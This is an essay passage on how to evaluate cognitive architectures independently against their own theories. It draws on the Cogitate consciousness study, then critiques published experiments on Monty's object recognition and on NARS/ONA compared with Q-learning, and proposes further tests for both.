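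The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience against the theories' own predictions. Global neuronal workspace theory, advocated by Stanislas Dehaene, associates consciousness with the broadcast of information across much of the brain and gives the frontal areas a large role. Integrated information theory, proposed by Giulio Tononi, associates consciousness with how the parts of a system work as a whole, and its supporters place it mainly in the back of the brain.

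Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the study, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt led the consortium, which favored neither theory, according to idw's press release *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025). The consortium and the theories' supporters agreed on the experiment, the conflicting predictions and what each possible outcome would mean. Ferrante and colleagues registered all this publicly in advance. Neutral laboratories then used scanners, magnetic sensors and, in some patients, electrodes inside the skull to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures for different lengths of time.

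| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the brain respond for as long as the picture is there | Found |
| Integrated information | Those areas stay synchronized with each other during that time | Not found |
| Global workspace | Frontal areas carry information about what the person sees | Found for some features only |
| Global workspace | Activity surges when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Second surge mostly missing |

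Each theory got something right but failed on a point that its own supporters had accepted as a test. A general comparison of the theories' merits could hardly have revealed such specific failures.

Dehaene, Tononi and their colleagues helped to plan the design and knew all of it. That did little harm, because theorists cannot rewire the volunteers' brains to make a prediction come true. Since the builders of an AI system can change it, an evaluation of Soar or AERA needs both advance predictions, like the consortium's, and the kind of concealment that AMBR tried.

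### What the evaluators read

The procedure could start with two evaluators who have no money or reputation at stake in the system. The builders give them a description of the mechanisms, a working copy, and a list of everything the system already knew or had trained on. They also hand over their past test results, including the bad ones, and name any parts they haven't built yet. Without the past results, an evaluator could spend a month deriving a prediction that the team has already checked many times.

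The builders know the code, so they should also show that the program does what their description says. If they don't, an evaluator may mistake an ordinary programming error for a failure of the theory. The National Academies call this check *verification* and distinguish it from *validation*, which is checking whether the model accurately represents what it is meant to. They found that developers often present verification as proof that a model is valid.

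Campbell and Bolton, citing John Anderson, note that anyone who turns a theory into a program has to make many decisions that have nothing to do with the theory, and that different programs can produce the same behavior. The builders should therefore mark which parts the theory requires and which they chose for convenience. After a failure, the evaluator can then replace a part chosen for convenience and see whether the problem goes away. The "convenient" label is much less credible if the builders add it only after the part fails.

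Each evaluator then works alone and writes down how an assumption of the theory leads to a mechanism, then an ability, then a pass mark. They compare what they wrote only when both have finished. Campbell and Bolton recommend that experts judging a model also work independently, because people who have formed an opinion tend to look for evidence that confirms it. If both evaluators derive the same requirement, the theory is probably clear on that point. If only one does, the other should try to explain why the requirement doesn't follow from the theory.

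### Letting the builders object before the run

The builders see the requirements but not the tasks, and have a fixed time to object in writing. They have to name the step in the chain they think is wrong and state what the theory predicts instead. The evaluators decide whether to accept each objection, and publish the original requirement, the objection and their decision.

An evaluator might reason that Ledger's separate records protect old objects from new ones, so Ledger should be able to learn five new objects that closely resemble the first five and lose no more than 5 points on the originals. The builders object that their sorting part files pictures by appearance. Their estimate that it misfiles 1% of pictures was for unrelated objects. With lookalikes, they expect it to misfile about half of the pictures that come without a name. Five objects with 30 pictures each make 150 pictures,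 135 of them without a name, so about 68 would go to the wrong record. By their earlier estimate, ten such errors lower the score on the originals by at most 3 points, so 68 could lower it by about 20.

The evaluator accepts the objection because it follows from the mechanism the builders had already described and leads to a better test. If misfiling causes the loss, a teacher who names the object in every picture should nearly eliminate it, since the sorting part then has nothing to decide. The builders commit to predicting a loss of 10 to 20 points with the usual names and at most 3 points with every picture named. If Ledger loses 15 points both times, the explanation in their objection is wrong.

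The builders may also object that the system still lacks a part it needs to meet a requirement. The evaluators can postpone that requirement if the builders name the part and listed it as missing at the start. They should not drop a requirement just because the builders expect the system to fail it.

### Running the system and publishing the result

After the deadline for objections, the builders hand over a final copy of the system and stop changing it. The evaluators generate the tasks only after this handover. They can make cheating harder by agreeing on more requirements than they intend to test. Suppose they agree on ten and draw four at random. If the builders had secretly written special code for five of the ten, the chance that all four would come from those five is 5 in 210, or about 2%.

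The evaluators operate the system themselves, after a rehearsal with practice tasks to check that it can receive inputs and give answers. A builder can stay on call for technical faults, but should see only the error message, not the task. The evaluators log every repair. They also decide beforehand when a crash counts as a failure and when they will restart the run, because a team with unlimited restarts could keep rerunning the system until it succeeded by chance.

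The evaluators should score a system only on its behavior. Bieger and colleagues call this *black-box* testing and consider it the fairer way to compare different systems. *White-box* testing also examines a system's internals, which helps to locate faults. The evaluators can record the system's memory and internal steps during the run and study them once the scores are final.

Evaluators need to save copies of the system during long tests. Laird and colleagues warn that when a trial lasts weeks or months, the system's behavior depends more and more on what it has experienced, and researchers can't repeat the trial many times. If evaluators save the system's complete state every few days, they can at least run several final tests from the same point, or go back to see when a problem began.

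The evaluators should publish the result whatever it is, by a date fixed in the original agreement. The builders can add a reply but can't block or edit the report. In Cogitate, by contrast, Dehaene and Tononi co-authored the *Nature* paper, and the consortium, including the theories' supporters, saw the full results of the first experiment at a meeting in Paris, according to the *Adversarial testing* project page. Joint authorship makes it harder for the supporters to disown the study. But in a test of a single AI system, it would give the builders a say in how the report describes a failure, with no rival co-author to argue back, so a separate reply is safer.

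AMBR's third goal was to make its tasks, models and data public, and evaluators of early general designs should do the same after the run. Other people can then check the scores, and the team can practice on the tasks, so the next evaluation will need new ones.

### Misreadings, scarce experts and money

An outsider may misunderstand an unusual theory and test for something it doesn't predict. The period for objections is meant to catch this, but it also lets the builders steer the test back toward what they know the system can do. Some contact between evaluators and builders is unavoidable, and AMBR's workshop allowed it too. The public record of objections shows how much the builders influenced the test. If they objected to eight of ten requirements, and the replacements were all tasks the system had done before, readers can discount the result. Evaluators could limit this steering by insisting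 that at least half of the final requirements concern things the team has never tried.

Finding evaluators may be the harder problem. Few people understand any one of these designs, and most of those who do have worked on it. The National Academies observed that researchers tended to stay within their own architecture's community, and that the two largest communities, Soar's and ACT-R's, had little to do with the others. A team working on a different design is a natural choice because it knows the general problems and has a motive to find weaknesses. Kristinn Thórisson, one of AERA's developers, and his colleagues have already tested a version of NARS on the cart-pole task, though they used a general test of learning. A rival team can derive demanding requirements, but someone neutral should grade the results.

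Evaluators need to follow the argument from the mechanism to the ability, but they don't need to understand every line of code. If two competent readers with full access to the documents can't derive a single requirement, they should report that the theory is too vague to test.

Small teams can't pay for a programme like AMBR, which had money from the Air Force laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and a Defense Department simulation office. Even an earlier Navy programme on models of learning lost its funding before the thorough comparison it was meant to finish with, according to Gluck, Pew and Young. The National Academies say the work is expensive because researchers have to build a simulation of the task, connect both people and architectures to it, and collect data from the people. AMBR was the only systematic comparison of several architectures on shared problems that the Academies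 knew of.

Much of that expense comes from comparing systems with people. If a theory makes no claim about human behavior, the evaluators can leave out the volunteers and use an existing simulation. A first evaluation could use two readers, one requirement and a narrow baseline. Teams could also trade evaluations, each spending a few weeks on the other's system without payment. A funder that wants more than this should set the money aside at the start of the grant, before the team knows whether it will want the result.

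### Disputes over a failed prediction

Researchers can still dispute a test when its predictions were fixed in advance. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate between supporters of different theories of consciousness as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. After the consortium announced its first results that year, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They argued that the tested predictions came from certain theorists and did not follow from the theory's central ideas.

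The signatories, who were critics of the theory, objected to the credit it was getting for the predictions that came true. Its supporters can use the same argument to dismiss the predictions that failed. If the link between integrated information and synchronized activity is loose, missing synchrony is only weak evidence against the theory. Neither camp has given up its theory, and supporters of the global workspace could similarly say that the volunteers had no reason to notice when a picture disappeared, so no second surge should have occurred.

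People do sometimes concede. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that Chalmers was right. The bet had a deadline and didn't depend on how anyone derived a prediction from a theory, so Koch had little room to dispute the result.

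A theory of an AI system can't be reduced to a bet like that, but its evaluators can reduce disputes. They can publish the derivations for outside comment before the run, so that anyone who thinks a prediction doesn't follow has to say so before the outcome is known. The Cogitate letter, by contrast, came after the first results. The evaluators and builders can also agree on what each combination of results would mean, as Ledger's team did with its separate and shared records.

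After the test, the builders can still object to how it was run. A broken sensor or a mislabeled task is a good reason to repeat a test, provided that the evaluators would also have repeated it after a pass. But it is too late to object to how the test was derived from the theory. If the builders did overlook something, they can revise the theory and ask for another evaluation with new tasks, but the first failure stays on the record, along with the deadline for objections.

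## Two designs tested against their own theories: Monty and NARS

Researchers working on Monty and NARS have published experiments that readers can check against each system's theory, but these experiments lacked the sealed tasks and independent graders of a full outside evaluation. Five questions help in interpreting the results. Did the test follow from the theory? Could the system have failed it? Did the compared systems have similar prior content and training? Would a narrow baseline also pass? Who chose the tasks?

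### How Monty learns an object

According to the theory behind Monty, a cortical column senses only a small patch of an object at a time, but it can learn the whole object by tracking how far and in which direction its sensor moves. It places each new sensation relative to earlier ones in a coordinate system called a *reference frame*. The theory proposes that people use reference frames even for abstract subjects such as mathematics, but the tests so far cover only household objects.

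Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, gave the first measurements of what Monty can do. Learning and recognizing a mug works like this:

1. A simulated camera looks at a small patch of the mug. A sensor module reports where the surface is, which way it faces, how it curves and what color it is.
2. A learning module stores this report at a point in the mug's reference frame.
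3. The sensor moves. The module adds the movement to its current location and stores the next report there.
4. To recognize an object later, the module keeps a large set of hypotheses. Each one combines an object, a rotation and a position on the object. After every movement, the module compares what it senses with what each hypothesis predicts, and adjusts the evidence for it.
5. The module stops when one hypothesis leads all the others by a fixed margin. If none does within a set number of steps, typically 500, it gives its best guess.

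The objects were 77 common household items from the public YCB collection. In most experiments, Monty learned each one in 14 orientations, for a total of 1,078 views. During learning, the researchers gave Monty labels for each object's identity and orientation. Monty is eventually supposed to learn without such labels, but Leadholm and colleagues did not test that.

### Noise, new rotations and false colors

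The first prediction was that Monty would still recognize objects under poor conditions, because noise in individual readings does not change an object's overall shape. Leadholm and colleagues added errors to Monty's measurements, including a typical error of 2 millimeters in each location, and rotated the objects to new random angles. In the hardest condition, they also replaced every color reading with the same bright blue.

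| Condition | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and everything blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. These are good results, and Monty could easily have done worse. But the experiment included no comparison system, so the figures don't show whether the task is hard for other programs that receive the same depth measurements.

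Monty's success with new rotations depends on geometry that its builders supplied. From its first observation, Monty calculates which rotations would make a stored piece of surface face the same way as the observed piece, so it doesn't need to have seen the object at a similar angle. Building this in is reasonable, but it gives Monty prior knowledge that a network learning about rotation from pictures starts without.

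The second prediction was that Monty would rely on shape more than on color or texture, as people do. The blue condition supports this, although the loss of 15 points shows that color also helped. Leadholm and colleagues also compared the evidence Monty gave to ten objects and found that cutlery, boxes and cups formed separate groups, with a mostly yellow cup far from a mostly yellow box of sugar.

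However, the builders wrote a preference for shape into the program. A mismatch in surface direction or curvature can lower the evidence for a hypothesis, while a mismatch in color can only fail to raise it. Monty could still have failed the blue test if its shape models had been poor, but the experiment didn't test the preference itself. A more informative experiment would let color mismatches count against a hypothesis too. If shape is the better guide, as the theory claims, this version should do worse than the original when colors change and little or no better when they don't.

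### Detecting symmetry

A plain cylinder looks the same at every rotation around its axis, so looking at it can't reveal its exact rotation. Leadholm and colleagues predicted that Monty would detect such symmetries without instruction. If several rotations of one object stay about equally likely for five steps in a row, Monty reports them as equivalent and stops.

To check these reports, the researchers rotated copies of Monty's model of the object and measured the average distance between the nearest points in the copies. Copies in supposedly equivalent rotations nearly coincided, while copies in random rotations did not. The test covered all 77 objects at five new angles each, with noise, but again included no comparison system.

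Symmetry also affects how the researchers score Monty. When Monty reports several equivalent rotations, they count only the one closest to the truth. This is fair for a cylinder, but it could hide mistakes if Monty classified objects as symmetric too readily. Leadholm and colleagues recognized this risk and used the same five-step rule throughout. An outside evaluator would also want to know how often Monty classifies an asymmetric object as symmetric and how often it misses a real symmetry. A mug with its handle out of sight would be a good test case.

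### Faster recognition through movement and voting

If movement is central to perception, moving well should speed up recognition. The simplest version of Monty pivots its camera at random. Another version follows the object's surface like a finger and tends to trace edges and rims. Leadholm and colleagues report that the second version reached a confident answer more often and in fewer steps, and was more accurate.

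Monty could then use what it had learned to choose its next move. When two objects are the likeliest matches, Monty lines up its models of them and finds the point on the likelier one that is farthest from the other. If a mug is the likeliest match and a soup can is second, this point is on the mug's handle, so Monty moves there to check for a handle.

This planning had a small measured benefit. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.4%, which is three more correct answers in 385 trials (77 objects at five angles each), and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that the finger-like version left little room for improvement, and they expect planning to matter more on harder tasks. An evaluator could test this by using only pairs of objects that differ in one small place, such as a fork and a spoon. It would also help to penalize Monty for distance traveled,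 because in the simulation the sensor jumps directly to the chosen point, which a robot's arm can't do.

Several learning modules can also work together, each with its own sensor. They do this by *voting*, in which each module sends the others a set of likely objects and where their sensors should be on those objects. Two modules that both sense mug-like surfaces support each other only if the distance between their sensors fits the same mug in the same position. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

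Some of that gain might not come from voting, because the system stopped as soon as two modules had reached an answer, however many modules there were. Suppose a module working alone takes anywhere from 0 to 100 steps, with every value equally likely. Even if the modules never communicated, the second one to finish would take 67 steps on average in a system of two, but only 22 in a system of eight. Running eight modules with voting switched off would show how much of the improvement comes from the votes.

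### Learning quickly, cheaply and without forgetting

To test Monty's predictions about learning, Leadholm and colleagues compared it with vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images. To make the comparison closer, they kept Monty's camera in one place and turned off its planned moves. The networks received pictures of whole objects, including depth, from the same angles.

After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them from new angles. A network trained from scratch on the same views identified about 30%, and it took 75 passes through the images to reach that. Limited to one pass, as Monty is, the network never did much better than chance. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A network already trained on 14 million other images was about as good as Monty at naming objects, but worse at judging their rotation from so few views.

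Neither network is an ideal match for Monty in prior knowledge. The one trained from scratch starts with no information about three-dimensional space, whereas Monty has the rules of rotation and movement built in. The other was pretrained on many photographs but no depth measurements. Leadholm and colleagues tuned the networks carefully, but they did not train them on artificially altered copies of the pictures, a standard way to make a network cope with new conditions, because they wanted Monty and the networks to learn from the same data. They also say that their main aim was not to prove Monty superior to every other system.

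The next test was continual learning. Monty and the pretrained network learned the 77 objects one at a time, and after each one the researchers tested them on all the objects learned so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly, and most of the decline came from similar objects becoming easier to confuse. The network forgot most of the earlier objects.

The theory explains this difference well. Monty stores new observations only in the current object's reference frame, leaving the others untouched, while the network adjusts all its connections each time. Leadholm and colleagues also address the possibility that Monty resists forgetting only because it takes more storage for each object. They report that Monty ended with about 4 million stored values, compared with the network's 86 million, and that an earlier model with a fixed capacity also resisted forgetting.

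But a much simpler program that stores everything, like Ledger's baseline before the evaluator limited its storage, doesn't forget either. Here, an evaluator could freeze the pretrained network, save its description of each of the 1,078 training pictures, and give each new picture the label of the closest saved description. If this program keeps its accuracy through all 77 objects, the test doesn't show that reference frames are needed to prevent forgetting.

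Finally, Leadholm and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each system used to learn. Training the network from scratch took roughly 34,000 times as many as training Monty. The pretrained network took about 528 million times as many, nearly all of them in its earlier training on 14 million images. That training happens once and serves many purposes, so the larger figure exaggerates the computation needed to add 77 objects. Fine-tuning alone took a third as many passes through the pictures as training from scratch, so it would have used about 11,000 times as many operations as Monty. Even this smaller ratio is strong evidence that Monty learns with little computation.

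Recognition scales less well. As with Ledger, the work Monty does to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows. The researchers expect later versions to merge models and reuse parts of objects, but the present results don't show whether that will work.

### Acting with too little knowledge and time

The theory of NARS starts from the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, a condition that Wang thinks every intelligent system has to face. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) summarizes the assumption in three parts: the system has to work in real time, it must always accept new input, and its processing speed and storage stay constant. The system can therefore never wait until it knows enough or has considered everything.

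NARS therefore bases its beliefs on counts of evidence. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how this works in OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), the version he developed. A typical belief is a rule such as "if the light is on and I press the switch, the light goes off." If the rule has worked in *p* of *w* cases, its *frequency* is *p*/*w* and its *confidence* is *w*/(*w* + 1). ONA combines them into one number when it has to choose an action:

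expectation = confidence × (frequency − ½) + ½.

A rule that worked the only time ONA tried it has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, so its expectation is 0.75. A rule that worked nine times out of ten has an expectation of about 0.86, so ONA chooses it over the rule with a single success. If ONA has no rule good enough to reach its goal in one step, it works backward, treating the conditions of a promising rule as new goals.

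According to its theory, ONA should learn from few examples and keep learning without separate training and testing phases. Its rules describe what actions do, not how much reward they bring, so it should be able to pursue a new goal without starting over. With less time or memory, its performance should decline gradually. *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (Wang, 2021) treats reasoning and learning as two aspects of one process, so a good test should require both.

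The theory's prediction about how quickly ONA recovers from a change is less clear. Hammer wants a system that keeps adapting at the same speed, and he rejects learning rates that fall over time. But in the formula above, each new case changes the frequency less as evidence builds up. Suppose an old rule worked 100 times out of 100 before the world changed, and a new rule has since worked three times out of three. The new rule's expectation is 0.875, and the old rule has to fail 14 times before its expectation drops below that. If the old rule had worked 1,000 times, it would have to fail 143 times. By this simplified calculation, ONA should recover more slowly from a change the longer it has practiced. Its other mechanisms may prevent this, and its developers should say whether they do before anyone runs the test.

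Eberding and colleagues nearly tested this when they reversed the controls on the cart-pole task, but they varied the length of practice for a different program, not ONA.

### Hammer's three games

Most published comparisons test ONA against Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate for that action and situation toward the reward it just received plus a discounted estimate of future reward.

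Hammer compared the two on simple versions of Space Invaders and Pong, and on a robot looking for food in a grid with walls. He gave both systems the same information. In Space Invaders, for example, each system learned only whether the enemy was to the left, to the right or straight ahead, and then whether it had scored a hit. He ran each system 10 times on each task, for 10,000 steps, and kept ONA's default settings throughout.

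| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid robot | Food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference was in the first version of Pong, where one command starts the bat moving and it keeps moving until another command stops it. The right action depends on whether the bat is already moving, but neither system could observe this. The Q-learner considers only the current situation and never learned to stop the bat. ONA looks for patterns in the last 20 events and learned to stop it in seven of its ten runs. When Hammer removed the stop action, the Q-learner caught up, which supports his explanation.

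This is a good experiment because it traces a difference in scores to a difference in design. But the advantage comes from a short memory of recent events, which other programs can have too. An evaluator could add the previous movement command to the Q-learner's description of the situation. If the Q-learner then also learned to stop the bat, the Pong result would not show that NARS is needed.

The result on the grid robot is uncertain because Hammer's table shows ONA finishing slightly ahead, but he writes that Q-learning had a slight lead at the end.

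Hammer also turned off a large part of ONA, the part that forms general categories, reasons about relations and uses knowledge from people, because it would have made the two systems harder to compare. Hammer kept the goal fixed too, because a Q-learner has to relearn its table when the goal changes. These choices made the comparison more even, but they left out most of what distinguishes NARS from a program that learns by trial and error.

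### Seven tasks from a public collection

In *NARS vs. Reinforcement learning*, Beikmohammadi (2022) tested the same two methods on tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test problems. He wrote the paper as a project for a university course on artificial general intelligence. He trained both methods on each task for 100,000 steps.

| Task | What the system has to do | Better system |
|---|---|---|
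| CliffWalking | Cross a grid without stepping off a cliff | Q-learning |
| Taxi | Pick up a passenger and deliver them | Q-learning |
| FlappyBird | Fly a bird through gaps between pipes | Q-learning |
| FrozenLake, small and large | Cross the ice without falling into a hole | ONA |
| FrozenLake, small and large, with slippery ice | The same, but two moves in three go sideways | ONA |

ONA lost on three of the seven tasks. Beikmohammadi found the slippery lakes most interesting, because ONA learned to cross them and the Q-learner did not. He concluded that the two methods did about equally well overall, with ONA ahead when the results of actions are unpredictable.

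The evidence for this is thin. Each system ran only once on each task, and a single run on slippery ice depends a good deal on luck. The Q-learner's settings were also poorly suited to slippery ice. Its learning rate was 0.7, so the latest outcome made up 70% of each new estimate, even though two moves in three went in an unintended direction. It discounted a reward ten moves away to less than 1% of its full value, which favors short routes over safer long ones. It also explored less after every attempt, whether or not it had reached the goal, and after 300 attempts it chose a random action only about 6% of the time.

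Beikmohammadi concedes that other settings might help the Q-learner, but points out that adjusting them for each task would defeat the purpose of testing a general method. That is a good reason to use the same settings for every task, but not a reason to use these particular ones. An evaluator could choose one set of settings on separate practice tasks, some with random outcomes, and then keep it for all seven tasks.

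ONA has an advantage here, since it reduces its exploration only when its rules start to predict well. But the study doesn't show how much this contributed, because Beikmohammadi's program gave ONA extra exploration by picking a random action whenever ONA had none to suggest.

ONA's losses are also hard to interpret because the Q-learner received more feedback on those tasks. On CliffWalking, the Q-learner lost a point for every step and 100 for falling off the cliff. On Taxi, it lost 10 points for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place. ONA received feedback only when it completed the task. On the lakes, where ONA won, both systems were rewarded only for reaching the goal. The pattern suggests that ONA does relatively well when feedback is rare, but differences between the tasks could also explain it.

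The FlappyBird comparison was uneven in another way. The bird's position consists of two numbers, its distance to the next pipe and its height relative to the gap. ONA received them as a single label such as "138_-4", with nothing to indicate that "138_-5" is nearly the same position. The Q-learner received the sum of their absolute values, 142 in this case, and still won, even though that sum doesn't show whether the bird is above or below the gap. A fair comparison would divide the positions into the same few ranges for both systems.

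In a later conference version, *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023) called NARS a promising alternative to reinforcement learning, with competitive results, particularly on unpredictable tasks. They were not part of the ONA team, but they were not entirely independent of it. They thanked Hammer for expert advice and for proofreading the manuscript, and he was an editor of the volume in which it appeared.

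### A newer benchmark that ONA cannot fail

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (April 2026) introduced a set of reasoning problems for testing programs that translate English into Narsese. Each problem comes with a Narsese version and a correct answer. To check each Narsese version, the researchers ran it through ONA and kept the problem only if ONA's answer was correct.

The researchers removed the versions that ONA got wrong. This is sensible quality control for a test of translators, but it means that ONA gets every stored version right when the same problems are used to judge NARS. A rejected problem may have had a faulty translation or exposed a faulty inference. To test NARS, an evaluator would have people check the rejected translations and then count how many of the correct ones ONA failed.

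### The same five questions for both designs

| Question | Monty | NARS against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Did the test follow from the theory? | Yes, for most of the predictions | Only in part |
| Could the system have failed? | Yes, but the builders had programmed the preference for shape | Yes, and it lost on three of ten tasks |
| Were prior content and training similar? | No, each side had different built-in knowledge | Similar in Hammer's games, less so in the Gym tasks |
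| Would a narrow baseline pass? | Probably | Yes, on most tasks |
| Who chose the tasks? | The builders, using a public set of objects | ONA's developer for three, an outsider for seven |

Monty's tests follow its theory much more closely. Leadholm and colleagues linked each result to a mechanism, such as reference frames, voting or separate storage, but they don't report setting any pass marks before the runs. They write that Monty's abilities emerged from building a system on neuroscience and not from working on one particular problem, yet they tested it on recognizing objects, the first use the program supports. Clay and colleagues had called Monty a simple, first-generation version of a design whose principles would carry over to later versions. Unless the builders say beforehand which results would count against those principles, they could blame a failure on the version and still credit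 a success to the principles.

A narrow baseline is likely to do well on Monty's recognition tasks. As Leadholm and colleagues explain, Monty tracks hypotheses in a way that resembles a particle filter, a method robots use to work out where they are. In 2014, other researchers used a particle filter to recognize objects held by a humanoid robot. One built only for recognition and given the same depth measurements as Monty might match it on all 77 objects. That wouldn't refute the theory, but it would mean that recognizing these objects is weak evidence for a general principle of the cortex.

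The NARS experiment already included a baseline, a small special-purpose program called a Q-learner. It matched or beat ONA on most of the tasks, so these tasks don't require the abilities that are supposed to set NARS apart. They do show that a system built for reasoning can learn simple skills about as well as a standard method. *DriftScript* describes NARS as attractive for agents that have to adapt to unforeseen environments, but the tasks didn't test this, because a game's rules and goal stayed the same throughout its 100,000 steps.

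Task selection was better in the NARS comparisons than in the Monty tests. OpenAI Gym was not designed for NARS, and Beikmohammadi published NARS's losses as well as its wins. Monty's builders chose every task themselves, though they used public objects and released their code, so others can repeat the work.

### One further test for Monty

An outside evaluator could test the central claim, that Monty recognizes objects by how their features are arranged. After the builders freeze the code, a computer would generate 20 pairs of objects. The two objects in each pair would have the same parts in different places. For example, one might be a cylinder with a handle near the top and a knob near the bottom, and the other might be the same cylinder with the handle and knob swapped.

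Monty learns all 40 objects and then must identify which member of a pair it is sensing, at new angles and with noise. A program that only counts kinds of surface would be right about half the time. Monty's builders might commit to an accuracy of at least 85%. They would also predict that a second copy of Monty, with its stored locations shuffled within each object, would score about 50%.

If the normal copy passes and the shuffled one doesn't, Monty's success depends on the arrangement. If both pass, Monty is using some other clue. The evaluator would run a particle filter on the same pairs and report its score next to Monty's. To distinguish Monty from the filter, the builders would have to name something a cortical column should do that an ordinary particle filter can't. Recognizing by touch an object that Monty has learned only by sight would be a good candidate, because Leadholm and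 colleagues expect modules with different senses to be able to vote with each other but have not yet shown it.

### One further test for NARS

The comparisons with Q-learning kept the goal fixed and did not deliberately limit memory, so an evaluator should change the goal during the test and limit memory. The test could use a grid of 250 cells with eight marked places. With four possible moves from each cell, the robot would have about 1,000 facts to learn about where each move leads. It would first practice going to the red place, passing the other marked places along the way, and then its goal would change to the blue place.

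If ONA's rules are independent of its goal, it should reach blue much sooner than a fresh copy that has never seen the grid. Its developers might commit to a prediction that it will take half as many steps. The Q-learner should gain little from its practice, since its table stores how useful each move is for reaching red. A simple program that records where each move leads and then searches for a route would also pass, so this first part can't show that NARS is needed.

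The second part limits every program to 200 facts, which creates the shortage that Wang's theory is about. The goal changes every 500 steps, and three of the eight places are the goal far more often than the rest. ONA is supposed to keep what has proved useful, so it should retain the routes to those three places and lose the others first. The route-finding program has the same limit and discards its oldest facts. If ONA reaches the common goals no faster than this program, then its way of managing scarce memory, which is the core of Wang's theory, has not helped on a task designed to reward it.
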